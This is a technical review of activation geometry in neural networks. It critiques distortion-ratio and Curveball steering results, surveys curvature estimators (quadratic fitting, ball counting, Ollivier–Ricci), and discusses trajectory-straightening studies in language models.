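The averaged metric adds a second error if the coordinates of the independently trained autoencoders don't match, and Raval and colleagues describe no step that aligns them. Suppose a flat cloud has standard deviations of 10 and 1 in two directions, and one VAE assigns the long direction to its first coordinate while another assigns it to its second. The averaged metric then stretches both coordinates by a factor of about 7.1, so two activations would appear about 7.1 apart whether they were 1 apart in the short direction or 10 apart in the long direction.

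The choice of examples could also inflate the ratio. The prompts asked for the starkest possible contrast between responses with and without the trait, so the two classes may form separate clusters. About half of random pairs have one activation in each class, so the length of the path between them would depend partly on how the decoders fill the gap between the clusters.

### What ratio to expect from curvature

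A sphere is a useful benchmark for the ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance. If two points on a sphere are an angle θ apart, the ratio is (θ/2) / sin(θ/2), whatever the sphere's radius. It reaches 1.57 for opposite points, but its average over random pairs on an ordinary sphere is π − 2, or about 1.14. On a sphere in thousands of dimensions, nearly all pairs are about 90 degrees apart, and the average is about 1.11. An average far above these values would mean that either the manifold winds or folds back on itself or the estimate is wrong. The ratio doesn't measure curvature, because a small sphere has the same average as a large one that bends much less.

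Ratios from neighbourhood graphs have no mismatch of units, but they depend heavily on the graph's settings. *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations* reports average ratios for four text-embedding models of 2.35 to 2.41 when each point has 10 neighbours, and 1.82 to 1.85 when it has 30. Changing the number of neighbours moved the average by more than 0.5, compared with less than 0.06 for changing the model. This suggests the ratio reflects the graph more than the model, as one would expect if paths zigzag between sparse points.

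### Curvature does not refute linearity

Even an accurate ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance well above 1 would not refute the linear representation hypothesis, because the activations can form a sphere when every feature has its own fixed direction. Lee and colleagues separate two claims that a test of the hypothesis could address: that a linear function of the activation recovers the feature, and that the model uses this representation to produce its output.

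The experiments by Raval and colleagues provide some evidence for both claims, because they produced two results that the linear hypothesis predicts. They trained linear classifiers to recognise the concepts in last-layer activations, and the classifiers' scores for steered responses were similar to a language-model judge's ratings. Adding a fixed vector to Llama's activations also raised the judge's rudeness score by 85.7 points out of 100.

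The ratio also depends on lengths, which the hypothesis doesn't require. Yao and colleagues classify quantities by the transformations that leave them unchanged. Uniform rescaling preserves ratios of distances, but multiplying every activation by 10 makes the ratio defined by Raval and colleagues roughly 10 times as large.

### When a straight push leaves the data

Straight-line steering can move activations off the data when the data is curved, but only if the step is large compared with the radius of curvature. On a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.1 along the tangent ends 0.005 from the circle, while a step of 1 ends 0.41 from it. Wurgaft and colleagues found that linear steering between weekdays passes through regions far from the model's natural outputs.

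Poor results at high steering strength are not evidence that the activation manifold is curved, because a strong enough push would also move activations off a flat one. For example, moving any point of a flat disc by more than the disc's diameter takes it outside the disc. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the damage from strong steering by assuming that outputs become less valid as activations move away from the manifold, but it doesn't assume a particular shape for the manifold.

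### How Curveball steering works

The steering method, Curveball, uses kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA), which applies PCA to nonlinear functions of the data. Curveball does not use the measured geodesics, the autoencoders or the distortion ratio.

1. Take the activations for a concept and, in effect, compute the products of up to two or three coordinates. Apply PCA to these products and keep 20 components. The polynomial kernel (x·y + γ)^p, with p equal to 2 or 3, does this without listing the products.
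2. Find the average position of each class in the 20-dimensional space, and the unit vector that points from the class without the trait to the class with it.
3. For each new token, project the current activation into this space and move it along the unit vector by a chosen strength.
4. Map the result back to activation space, then add the part of the original activation that the projection had lost.

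The last step can only be approximate, because most points in the space of products correspond to no activation. For example, with a single coordinate x, the products are x and x². The values 1 and −1 become the points (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The point halfway between them, (0, 1), corresponds to no value of x, because x would have to be 0 and x² would have to be 1.

A straight path in this space becomes a curved path in activation space, but the method does not ensure that the curve is a geodesic or that it follows the data. Better or worse steering would therefore neither confirm nor refute the distance measurements.

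### The test on synthetic spheres

Raval and colleagues first compared Curveball with linear steering on synthetic spheres, varying the curvature κ and the steering strength. Curveball did better in 72.9% of conditions. The two methods performed similarly when κ was below 2, but linear steering failed badly above about 8, and its disadvantage grew with steering strength.

Part of this result may come from the design of the test. A sphere can become more curved only by shrinking, so a push of fixed length overshoots a highly curved sphere by more. The same push would also overshoot a flat disc that shrank by the same factor.

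For the synthetic data, Curveball also mapped points back by taking a weighted average of the training points. This average stays within the region the training points span, however strong the push, whereas linear steering can leave it. Applying the same averaging after a linear push would show how much of Curveball's stability comes from this step.

### Results in language models

For the multiple-choice concepts, the table gives the largest increase in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. For tones of writing, it gives the increase in the judge's score out of 100.

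| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

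Curveball had the larger effect in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. For tones of writing, linear steering won four comparisons and Curveball three, with one tie. Some of the losses were large, such as 28.2 against 54.9 for humour in Llama. Raval and colleagues suggest that the geometry may differ between concepts. If so, Curveball's advantage should be greatest for the concepts with the highest ratios. Researchers could check this across all 16 comparisons once they have corrected the ratio.

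The linear baseline used PCA to find its direction. In Phi, it raised the scores for tone by 61 to 90, but raised the probability of the matching answer on multiple-choice questions by at most 2.9 points. That small gain could be due to a poorly chosen direction, so a useful second baseline would be difference-in-means steering, which adds the difference between the two classes' average activations. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), which describes Curveball as perhaps the most closely related method, proposes a method that reduces exactly to difference-in-means steering when the kernel is linear. Changing only the kernel in that method would isolate the effect of nonlinearity.

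The table also doesn't show whether steering damaged the responses in other ways. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 steering and baseline methods on two Gemma models and found that side effects generally grew with the strength of the intended effect. Any activation-steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. The paper lists Curveball but did not test it, so how its side effects compare with those of linear steering remains unknown.

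### Adapting to the input

Raval and colleagues attribute Curveball's gains to adapting the push to each activation. They split the activations without the trait into clusters and computed a linear steering vector for each cluster. These vectors differed substantially from the single vector for the whole dataset.

They also measured whether Curveball's push on an activation was longer when its paired example from the other class was farther away. In Llama, the rank correlation between push length and distance was 0.54 for self-awareness, 0.43 for power-seeking and 0.38 for wealth-seeking, the three multiple-choice concepts on which Curveball outperformed linear steering. For the other five concepts, the correlation was between −0.42 and 0.14, and linear steering did better on four of them. These results suggest that adapting push length matters, but they cover only eight concepts.

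Neither kind of adaptation requires curvature. If a flat space contains several clusters at different distances from the target, adding a separate vector for each cluster will work better than adding the same vector to all of them.

### Steering along measured paths

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) tested the link between distance and steering more directly by steering along smoothed versions of the paths they had measured. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 character descriptions, averaged each character's activations over 40 questions, and built a neighbourhood graph. The ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance was most often between 1.15 and 1.25.

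For the quarter of character pairs with the highest ratios, steering Llama along the graph path scored 0.72 for the coherence of intermediate characters, compared with 0.58 for a straight line. Human raters scored the naturalness of the dialogues at 3.91 out of 5 for the graph path and 3.18 for the straight line. For pairs with low ratios, the naturalness scores were almost equal, at 3.72 and 3.65. One would expect this pattern if curvature made straight-line steering fail.

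However, this ratio also mixes units. Xu and colleagues count a step as longer if it goes in a direction where nearby characters vary little, but divide the total by ordinary straight-line distance. A flat cloud with uneven spread would therefore also have high ratios for some pairs.

They partly separated the two effects by testing how often each distance identified which of two characters behaved more like a third. In Llama, straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time. Reweighting directions without a graph raised this to 64.3%, an unweighted graph distance raised it to 65.8%, and combining the two raised it to 68.2%. Graph paths therefore add information beyond the reweighting, but a graph also reflects where the data are dense, so this improvement doesn't establish that the space is curved.

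### A control with two flat clouds

Raval and colleagues' results support a narrower conclusion than they draw. In two small models, steering with a polynomial kernel usually changed multiple-choice answers more than one linear method did, and the best steering direction varied across activations.

To test for curvature, researchers could generate two Gaussian clouds for each concept, with the same means and covariances as the activations of the two classes. Unlike a single Gaussian cloud, these would reproduce any gap between the classes. They would then train one encoder with several decoders on the real activations, train another such ensemble on the artificial clouds, and compute the corrected ratio for both. If the ratios match, the measurement provides no evidence of curvature.

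Even if the real activations have a clearly higher ratio, curvature may not matter for steering. Testing this would require comparing steering along the measured geodesics with steering by a separate linear vector for each cluster, with both methods at strengths that cause equal side effects.

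## Curvature of an activation manifold

Curvature describes how a manifold bends at each point, and it can distinguish a rolled sheet from a sphere. A distortion ratio above 1 shows only that the manifold bends somewhere between two points, and both shapes can produce one. Curvature is harder to estimate than distance because it depends on second derivatives, which small errors in the data can overwhelm.

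### Principal curvatures and the Gauss equation

Near a point p on a d-dimensional manifold, d coordinates u give a position within the tangent space, and D − d more give the height along the directions perpendicular to it, the normal directions. The height along normal direction α is approximately

½ uᵀH_α u,

where H_α is a symmetric d × d matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvalues of H_α are the principal curvatures for that normal direction. On a surface in three-dimensional space, each one is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the surface along one of two perpendicular directions, with a sign for which way it bends.

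Principal curvatures are extrinsic. A tube of radius 1 has principal curvatures of 1 and 0, although it is only a rolled sheet. The Gauss equation combines them into an intrinsic quantity. For two perpendicular tangent directions i and j, the intrinsic curvature of the surface they span is

K(i, j) = Σ_α [H_α(i, i) · H_α(j, j) − H_α(i, j)²],

where the sum runs over the normal directions. For a surface in three-dimensional space, this is just the product of the two principal curvatures. A rolled sheet bends in only one direction, so one factor is 0 and so is the product.

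The scalar curvature S is the sum of K(i, j) over all ordered pairs of different directions, so each pair counts twice. S is 2 for an ordinary sphere of radius 1 and d(d − 1) for a d-dimensional one. The table compares S with two common extrinsic summaries: the average of the principal curvatures, called the mean curvature, and the average of their absolute values.

| Surface | Principal curvatures | Mean curvature | Average absolute value | Scalar curvature |
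|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube of radius 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sphere of radius 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Saddle | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The average absolute value measures how much a manifold bends, but we can't use it to tell whether the bending is intrinsic because it is the same for all three surfaces.

All these quantities depend on scale. Multiplying every activation by c divides the principal curvatures by c and the scalar curvature by c². The typical size of activations changes from layer to layer, so curvatures are comparable between layers only after normalisation, for example by multiplying each principal curvature by the typical distance of the activations from their mean. This normalisation does not correct for uneven stretching. Stretching a unit circle to twice its width changes its curvature from 1 everywhere to values between 0.25 and 2. At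 the last layer, such stretching need not affect a model's output probabilities.

### Fitting a quadratic surface

The most direct way to estimate curvature is to fit the matrices H_α to the data. Sritharan, Wang and Hormoz (2021), in *Computing the Riemannian curvature of image patch and single-cell RNA sequencing data*, do this in four steps:

1. Collect all the data points within a chosen radius of p.
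2. Apply PCA to them. Take the d directions with the most variance as the tangent space and the rest as the normal directions.
3. For each normal direction, fit the points' heights with a quadratic function of their tangent coordinates. The second-order coefficients give H_α.
4. Use the Gauss equation to compute the scalar curvature.

Each H_α has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 55 at d = 10 and 1,275 at d = 50. The fit uses the same neighbours for every normal direction, so a large D doesn't increase the number of points needed to solve for the coefficients. But the neighbours must also be close enough to p for a quadratic to describe the manifold. If 10,000 random points fill a ten-dimensional cube, a ball holding 55 of them has a radius of about 0.54 times the cube's width, and a fit over that distance gives little information about the curvature at p.

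A smaller neighbourhood makes the fit more sensitive to noise. At a distance of 0.1, a unit circle deviates from its tangent line by only 0.005, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is twice as large as that deviation. Cao, Li and colleagues (2019) also point out in *Efficient Weingarten Map and Curvature Estimation on Manifolds* that a close fit to the positions doesn't guarantee accurate curvature. For example, the curve y = 0.01 sin(10x) stays within 0.01 of a straight line, but at its peaks it bends as sharply as a unit circle.

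Cao and colleagues instead estimate how the normal directions turn along the manifold, which gives the same matrices from first derivatives. On a torus, this was more accurate than quadratic fitting, with and without noise. They prove that the mean squared error shrinks as n^(−4/(d+4)) for n points, assuming that the tangent spaces are known exactly. At this rate, halving the root-mean-square error takes 8 times as many points on a surface, 128 times as many in ten dimensions and about 134 million times as many in 50.

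A large D causes a different problem, because errors from thousands of normal directions add up in the Gauss equation. The equation subtracts the square of each off-diagonal entry, so independent errors in those entries lower the estimated scalar curvature on average. Suppose a flat ten-dimensional manifold lies in a 4,096-dimensional space, and each entry of H_α has an independent error with standard deviation 0.01. The expected estimate is about −37 instead of 0. For comparison, a ten-dimensional unit sphere has a scalar curvature of 90. Averaging absolute values also turns errors into apparent bending, because positive and negative errors cannot cancel.

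The fit also needs a value for d, so an error in the estimated dimension affects the curvature estimate. If d is too high, the fit treats a normal direction as part of the tangent space and misses any bending along it. For example, if d is set to 2 for a circle in a plane, no normal directions remain and the estimated curvature is zero. If d is too low, the fit treats a tangent direction as height, and variation along the manifold appears as scatter around the fitted surface.

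### Counting points in a ball

Scalar curvature also affects volume, which makes it possible to estimate without finding a tangent space. A small ball on a positively curved manifold, containing every point within geodesic distance r of its centre, has less volume than a flat ball of the same radius. On a negatively curved manifold it has more. If v_d is the volume of a flat d-dimensional ball of radius 1, then

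volume / (v_d r^d) = 1 − S r² / (6(d + 2)) + terms of order r⁴.

Hickok and Blumberg count the data points within many different radii of a point and divide the counts by an estimate of the local density to get volumes. They divide these by the volumes of flat balls with the same radii, fit a quadratic curve to the ratios, and multiply its quadratic coefficient by −6(d + 2) to get S. The method needs only the distances between data points, which can come from a neighbourhood graph. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the estimate converges to the true scalar curvature as the sample grows, and that small errors in the distances cause only small errors in the estimate.

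However, the change in volume is small. On a unit sphere, S = 2 and d = 2, so a ball of radius 0.5 has about 2% less area than a flat disc. A count of N points has a relative sampling error of about 1/√N, so the ball must contain roughly 2,300 points for the error to be as small as the effect, which means about 38,000 points on the whole sphere. Estimating the curvature to within 10% would take 100 times as many.

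In higher dimensions, a unit sphere's curvature has a larger effect on the volume of a ball of fixed radius, but fewer sampled points fall in the ball. On a ten-dimensional unit sphere, a ball of radius 0.5 has 27% less volume than a ball of the same radius in flat space, and it contains on average less than one of 10,000 random points on the sphere.

Hickok and Blumberg used much larger balls. With 10,000 points on a unit sphere, they fitted over radii up to π/2, where the ball covers half the sphere. The deficit there is 19%, and the sampling error is only about 1.4%. But a large ball averages curvature over a wide area, which hides local variation. On a torus and a hyperboloid, the estimates had the right sign and followed the changes in curvature across the surface, but they were inaccurate where the curvature was lowest.

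Large radii also introduce a bias, because the fit ignores terms of order r⁴. Even with exact volumes, fitting over radii up to π/2 gives a scalar curvature of about 1.89 instead of 2 for an ordinary unit sphere, and about 23 instead of 42 for a seven-dimensional one. This may explain why Hickok and Blumberg's estimates for spheres were unexpectedly low when they supplied the exact geodesic distances. Their method's accuracy fell as the dimension rose from 2 to 7, and was comparable to that of Sritharan and colleagues' method.

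The two methods seem to differ more in their response to noise. On a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no separate inside and outside, the method of Sritharan and colleagues gave curvature of the wrong sign when the data included Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01. Hickok and Blumberg attribute this sensitivity to the need to estimate tangent spaces. Their own method gave the right sign on a sphere with the same noise. At a standard deviation of 0.03, it gave the wrong sign with one of two ways of estimating density. Using straight-line distances to estimate density improved the results considerably.

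These tests favour ball counting on noisy surfaces, but the comparison is between different shapes, and the sphere was in three-dimensional space. Noise of 0.01 per coordinate barely affects distances in three dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions it can dominate them and obscure the small volume differences that ball counting relies on.

An error in d can also look like curvature, even on flat data. If the assumed dimension is one too high, the ratio of volumes falls in proportion to 1/r, which looks like positive curvature. If it is one too low, the ratio rises with r, which looks like negative curvature.

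Methods that don't use the surrounding space aren't necessarily more accurate. Sritharan and colleagues also tried an intrinsic method that infers curvature from how heat would spread across the manifold. With 10,000 points on a unit sphere, its estimates were always above 3, though the correct value is 2. Bringing the estimate down to about 2.5 took around 10 million points.

### Ricci curvature from a graph

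Ricci curvature gives more detail than the single number S but less than the Gauss equation. For a given tangent direction, it is the sum of K over the d − 1 surfaces that pair this direction with each of d − 1 directions perpendicular to it and to each other. It describes whether paths that start out parallel in this direction converge on average, as meridians do towards a pole, or spread apart.

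Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which Saidi and colleagues used to find false links in neighbourhood graphs, measures the same effect. On a manifold, it compares balls of radius ε around two nearby points x and y. The average distance between matched points, divided by the distance from x to y, replaces the average number of hops. On a sphere, matched points are on average closer together than x and y are, so the curvature is positive. When ε is small and x and y are close, it is approximately ε²/(2(d + 2)) times the Ricci curvature in the direction from x to y. On a unit sphere with ε = 0.5, this is only about 0.03.

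*Ollivier curvature of random geometric graphs converges to Ricci curvature* (van der Hoorn, Lippner and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof that Ollivier curvature can recover a manifold's curvature from a random graph. The companion paper, *Ollivier-Ricci curvature convergence in random geometric graphs* (van der Hoorn, Cunningham and colleagues, 2020), adds that convergence requires a definition that uses larger neighbourhoods than each point's immediate links. García Trillos and Weber (2023) note in *Continuum Limits of Ollivier's Ricci Curvature on data clouds* that the main proof uses the true geodesic distances. A second version uses only straight-line distances, but it depends on a result so far proved only in two dimensions.

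García Trillos and Weber extend the proof to estimated distances and give an error bound for finite samples. The estimates must be more accurate than straight-line distances. On a unit circle, the straight line between two points a distance ε apart is shorter than the arc by about ε²/24 of the arc's length. The curvature signal is also proportional to ε², so moving the points closer together doesn't make the error small relative to the signal. García Trillos and Weber suggest correcting each straight-line distance with an estimate of how much the manifold bends between the two points. That estimate can come from the matrices H_α, but then errors in the quadratic fit also affect the graph method.

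Their bound on the error is proportional to

ε + (log n)^p / (n^(1/d) ε³),

plus the error in the estimated bending. The power p is 3/4 on a surface and 1/d in higher dimensions. The first term favours small balls and the second favours large ones. Ignoring the logarithm, the best choice of ε makes the bound proportional to n^(−1/(4d)). Halving it then takes 16^d times as many points, which is 256 times as many on a surface and more than a trillion times as many in ten dimensions. The actual error may shrink faster, since this is only an upper bound.

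The theorem also assumes that the points are uniformly distributed and lie exactly on a smooth manifold without boundary. It therefore doesn't cover the usual neighbourhood graph, which links each activation to its K nearest neighbours by straight-line distance. Ollivier–Ricci curvature can still help identify false links in such a graph, but treating its values as estimates of the manifold's Ricci curvature requires further evidence.

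### Curvature profiles in image classifiers

Early studies of neural networks created artificial neighbours because real data had too few close ones. Yu, Long and Hopcroft (2018), in *Curvature-based Comparison of Two Neural Networks*, used the Gauss equation to compare the intrinsic curvature of two copies of AlexNet trained from different random starts. They split each image into components by singular value decomposition and removed different sets of the faintest ones, making 10,648 nearly identical images. The resulting activations were within 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 of each other in the last three layers, while those of two random images were on average about 320, 100 and 90 apart.

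Kaufman and Azencot applied this idea to many more networks in 2023, using 1,024 artificial neighbours for each image. At each layer, they fitted the matrices H_α and averaged the absolute principal curvatures. In ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, the average rose from 0.00016 at the input to 3.0 at the output. Most of the increase came in the first layers and at the last layer, with a plateau of around 0.1 between them. Other ResNet and VGG networks had similar profiles. In untrained VGG networks, the curvature instead fell to nearly zero in the second half of the network.

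The low curvature value at the input results from how the neighbours were made. Each artificial image is the original with some of a fixed set of components removed, so all of them lie in a flat subspace. This is not evidence that natural images lie on a flat manifold. Each component is also either fully present or fully absent, which gives only two positions along its direction, too few to show a bend.

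The jump at the output may partly reflect the number of coordinates. Kaufman and Azencot average over all D − d normal directions, including those in which the manifold doesn't bend. Suppose a layer with 512 coordinates, such as the next-to-last layer of ResNet-18, contains an ordinary unit sphere. The sphere bends in only one of 510 normal directions, so the average curvature is about 0.002. In the ten-coordinate output layer, the same sphere has eight normal directions and the average is 0.125, about 64 times as high. The measured jump is smaller, from around 0.1 to 3.0, or about 30 times.

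This effect could also account for part of the link with accuracy. Kaufman and Azencot found that networks with a larger jump, relative to their average curvature, classified more accurately. They tested this partly by training networks on between 10 and 100 classes from CIFAR-100. If each network had one output per class, networks trained on more classes had more normal directions at the output, which would shrink the jump. They also had a harder task. The jump was smaller for all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10 and only mild on ImageNet, which is consistent with this effect. But the profile for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, closely resembled the others, so the number of outputs may not explain everything.

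Comparisons within a single architecture and dataset avoid this problem. Kaufman and Azencot trained ResNet-50 with four regularisation settings, and the relative jump was 14, 14 and 13 with regularisation but 8 without it. In ResNet-18, the jump grew during training along with accuracy. These results are better evidence that curvature at the output changes with learning, although curvature still depends on scale. Doubling all the weights and biases of the last layer would halve its curvature without changing any predicted class. Dividing the jump by the average curvature across layers doesn't correct for this, because only one layer's scale has changed.

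Kaufman and Azencot also found that curvature did not follow intrinsic dimension across layers. Ansuini and colleagues had suspected that the last layers are highly curved, since their linear dimension is much higher than their intrinsic dimension, but the relative difference between the two predicted the measured curvature poorly. When Kaufman and Azencot replaced TwoNN with two other dimension estimators, the estimated dimension d changed considerably but the curvature profile kept its shape. The shape was also similar when they instead averaged the intrinsic curvatures from the Gauss equation. The profile therefore doesn't depend on one choice of summary, but these checks don't show that its values are correct. The method was validated only on two-dimensional surfaces, where each H_α has three unknown entries. With 1,024 neighbours, the regression cannot determine all its coefficients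 once d exceeds 43.

### Estimates for language models

Artificial neighbours are harder to make for text than for images. Removing a faint component from an image barely changes how it looks, but the smallest possible change to a text replaces a whole token. Researchers could perturb the token embeddings slightly, but the resulting activations would not come from any real text.

Mabrok used ordinary activations from models in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. As evidence for a smooth manifold, Mabrok cites near-zero curvature values from a proxy based on local PCA. A common proxy of this kind is the local-PCA residual, the share of a neighbourhood's variance that lies outside its first d principal components. On a smooth manifold without noise, the residual arises because the manifold bends away from its tangent space.

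The residual depends on the size of the neighbourhood as well as the curvature. It is approximately κ²r²/15 for points spread evenly along a short arc of curvature κ that extends a distance r on each side of its centre. On a unit circle, this is 1.7% at r = 0.5 but only 0.07% at r = 0.1. The residual can therefore be near zero on a curved manifold if the neighbourhood is small compared with the radius of the bend. To estimate κ, researchers would also need to know r and check that the residual grows in proportion to r².

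The number of components can also determine the result. If researchers keep enough components to capture 95% of the variance, the residual is at most 5% on any cloud. If they keep one fewer than the number of points in the neighbourhood, it is zero. Keeping too few components raises the residual, even in a flat cloud. If a flat cloud has equal variance in ten directions, for example, nine components leave a residual of 10%. Noise also raises the residual. A low residual is compatible with a smooth manifold but isn't strong evidence for one, because a Gaussian cloud could have a low residual too.

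Computing time has been another obstacle. *Efficient Mean Curvature Computation on High-Dimensional Data Manifolds* (Levada, 2026) speeds up an earlier estimator of mean curvature that needed on the order of D⁴ operations per point. An exact algebraic identity removes the slowest step, and an approximation then reduces the order to k²D + kD(k − 1)² for k neighbours. With k = 50 and D = 4,096, that is about 5 × 10⁸ operations instead of 3 × 10¹⁴, ignoring constant factors. In experiments on real datasets, the new version ran 50 to 300 times faster.

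The approximation is needed because 50 neighbours can vary in at most 49 directions. For the other 4,047, Levada substitutes the average over random orientations, so the values for most directions are assumed rather than measured. The estimator also uses the squared coordinates of the local principal directions, which change when the activation space is rotated, whereas true mean curvature does not. Researchers should therefore check that the method gives the same value for a sphere of known radius in several orientations before applying it to activations. Speeding up the calculation also does not reduce the distances between neighbours.

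Like graph distance, curvature is most practical to estimate for densely sampled concepts with one or two dimensions. The estimate needs one second-order coefficient per normal direction for a one-dimensional concept, such as days of the year, and three for a two-dimensional concept. In the two-dimensional case, the Gauss equation can then show whether the surface is intrinsically curved or flat but rolled up.

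## The bending of token-by-token trajectories

As a language model reads a text, its activation at a given layer moves to a new point with each token. Joining these points in order gives a path. Many papers on language models measure how sharply this path turns and call it "curvature", though it is not the curvature of a manifold.

If x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are the activations, the step from token k to the next is v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k. The trajectory angle is the angle between two successive steps:

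θ_k = arccos( v_k · v_{k+1} / (‖v_k‖ ‖v_{k+1}‖) ).

An angle of 0 degrees means the path continues straight, and 180 degrees means it doubles back. Researchers usually average the angle over a sentence.

### A bent path on a flat manifold

The trajectory angle depends on the order of the points, but a manifold's curvature does not. Suppose four points lie at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a straight line, which has zero curvature. Visiting them in that order gives two angles of 0 degrees, while visiting them in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 gives two angles of 180 degrees.

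The angle also depends on the spacing of the points. On a circle, 20 evenly spaced points give angles of 18 degrees and 360 points give angles of 1 degree, whatever the circle's radius.

Menger curvature is closer than the trajectory angle to the usual meaning of curvature. It is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points, or 4K/(abc) for a triangle with area K and sides a, b and c. It is 1 for points on a circle of radius 1 and 0.5 for points on a circle of radius 2, however the points are spaced. Like a manifold's principal curvatures, and unlike the trajectory angle, it depends on scale. But it still describes an ordered path rather than the surface it lies on, so a zigzag across a flat sheet has a high Menger curvature.

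### The 120-degree baseline

A path through unrelated points turns by an average of 120 degrees at each intermediate point. The turn at the middle of three points is 180 degrees minus the interior angle of their triangle at that point. The three interior angles add up to 180 degrees, so if the points come in random order, the interior angle at the middle one averages 60 degrees and the turn averages 120. This is true of any cloud of points, flat or curved, in any number of dimensions.

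In high dimensions, almost every triple of independent points has a turning angle close to the average of 120 degrees. If each of the D coordinates has variance σ², the steps v₁ = x₂ − x₁ and v₂ = x₃ − x₂ each have squared length of about 2Dσ². The middle point x₂ enters the first step with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, so v₁ · v₂ is about −Dσ² and the cosine of the angle is about −½. If the steps were independent instead of the points, the angle would be about 90 degrees.

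The wrong baseline can reverse the meaning of a result. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, fitted a straight line to GPT-2's activations for three successive words and compared its direction with the step to the next word. At layer 6, the average absolute cosine was 0.44, which Barenholtz compared with 0.029, the value for random vectors in 768 dimensions. But because the fitted line and the next step share a point, even independent points give a cosine of −0.5, or 0.5 in absolute value. The 0.44 is therefore slightly below the correct baseline and isn't evidence that the path keeps its direction. One word later, when the line and the step no longer share a point, the value was 0.10.

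The distance between the actual activation and the extrapolated line helped predict how long people took to read each word, after accounting for how predictable the word was. This finding doesn't depend on the baseline, but it doesn't show that the activations follow a line.

### From videos to sentences

The measure comes from research on vision. In 2019, Olivier Hénaff and colleagues proposed that the visual system straightens the winding path that a video traces through pixel space, so that the brain can predict what comes next by continuing the line. They estimated that human perception straightened natural videos by about 30 degrees.

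Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, then recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. They compared the recorded trajectories with those of simulated neurons whose responses kept the angles of the original video. The recorded trajectories were typically about 10 degrees straighter than the simulated ones for natural videos, while for artificial videos that faded from the first frame to the last they were about 24 degrees more bent. The comparison was necessary because estimates of the angle are severely biased in high dimensions. For example, if a perfectly straight path has steps of length 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 4,096 coordinates raises the measured angle from 0 to about 71 degrees.

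*Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories* (Hosseini and Fedorenko, 2023) measured the angle between successive token-to-token steps in 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the average angle fell from about 120 degrees at the input to about 110 in the middle layers, then rose again. Simulated random points averaged 119.99 degrees, which confirmed the expected baseline of 120.

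An untrained copy of the model showed no systematic change in curvature across layers. The drop in curvature was larger in bigger models, and it grew with training data up to 100 million tokens. The model's own continuations of sentences had straighter trajectories than the human originals. In the middle layers, less predictable sentences had more curved trajectories, and curvature was more strongly related to predictability than to word frequency alone.

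Hosseini and Fedorenko suggest that straighter paths help the model predict the next word by linear extrapolation, but extrapolation works badly at 110 degrees. If every step has length 1 and the path turns by an angle θ, continuing the last step misses the next activation by 2 sin(θ/2), which is 1.73 at 120 degrees and 1.64 at 110. Predicting no movement misses by only 1, so extrapolation is the better guess only below 60 degrees. The path could still be much straighter along some directions in activation space, with variation from word to word hiding this in the average.

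They also acknowledge that trajectories could straighten because the model tracks context that changes slowly. If activations, measured from their average, have a correlation of ρ between neighbouring tokens and ρ² between tokens two apart, the cosine of the trajectory angle is −(1 − ρ)/2. A correlation of 0.32 is then enough to lower the angle to 110 degrees, even though the path has no tendency to continue in the same direction. Straightening does not seem to require training on next-word prediction either, because the angle also fell in the later layers of BERT, which learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides.

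### Does bending affect the model's uncertainty?

*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) tests whether the angle affects predictions, which Hosseini and Fedorenko did not test. At each token in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, it compares the average of the three most recent angles with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p log₂ p, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens.

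The correlation peaked at about 0.15 in the middle layers, so the angle accounts for about 2% of the variation in entropy. The length of the activations and the distance between them predicted entropy less well in those layers. King and colleagues also controlled for token frequency by measuring how much the angle improved a prediction based on frequency alone. In Pythia's checkpoints, the angle predicted entropy only weakly at the start of training, and the correlation rose sharply after about 0.7% of training.

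They then moved one token's activation at a middle layer by a fifth of the length of the next step, let the model finish its computation, and recorded the changes in angle and entropy. They repeated this 300 times for each token. When they moved the activation within the plane of its two latest steps, a larger angle tended to come with higher entropy. They found no reliable relationship between angle and entropy when they moved it in random directions or along the directions in which activations vary most overall.

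The result for random directions is weak evidence that the path's own plane is special. A random direction in GPT-2 XL's 1,600-dimensional space typically has only about 1/28 of its length in that plane. Most of the movement along a random direction therefore affects the output without much effect on the latest angle, which would hide any relationship between the two.

The positive result within the plane is more informative, but it has another possible explanation. Moving an activation within this plane changes how much of the previous two tokens' activations is mixed into it. If the steps keep their length, a larger angle brings the activation closer to the one from two tokens earlier. Entropy could therefore rise because the activation carries more information about that earlier token, rather than because the path bends more. The relationship also reversed in Pythia's late layers, where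 movements within the plane scrambled the model's ranking of next tokens.

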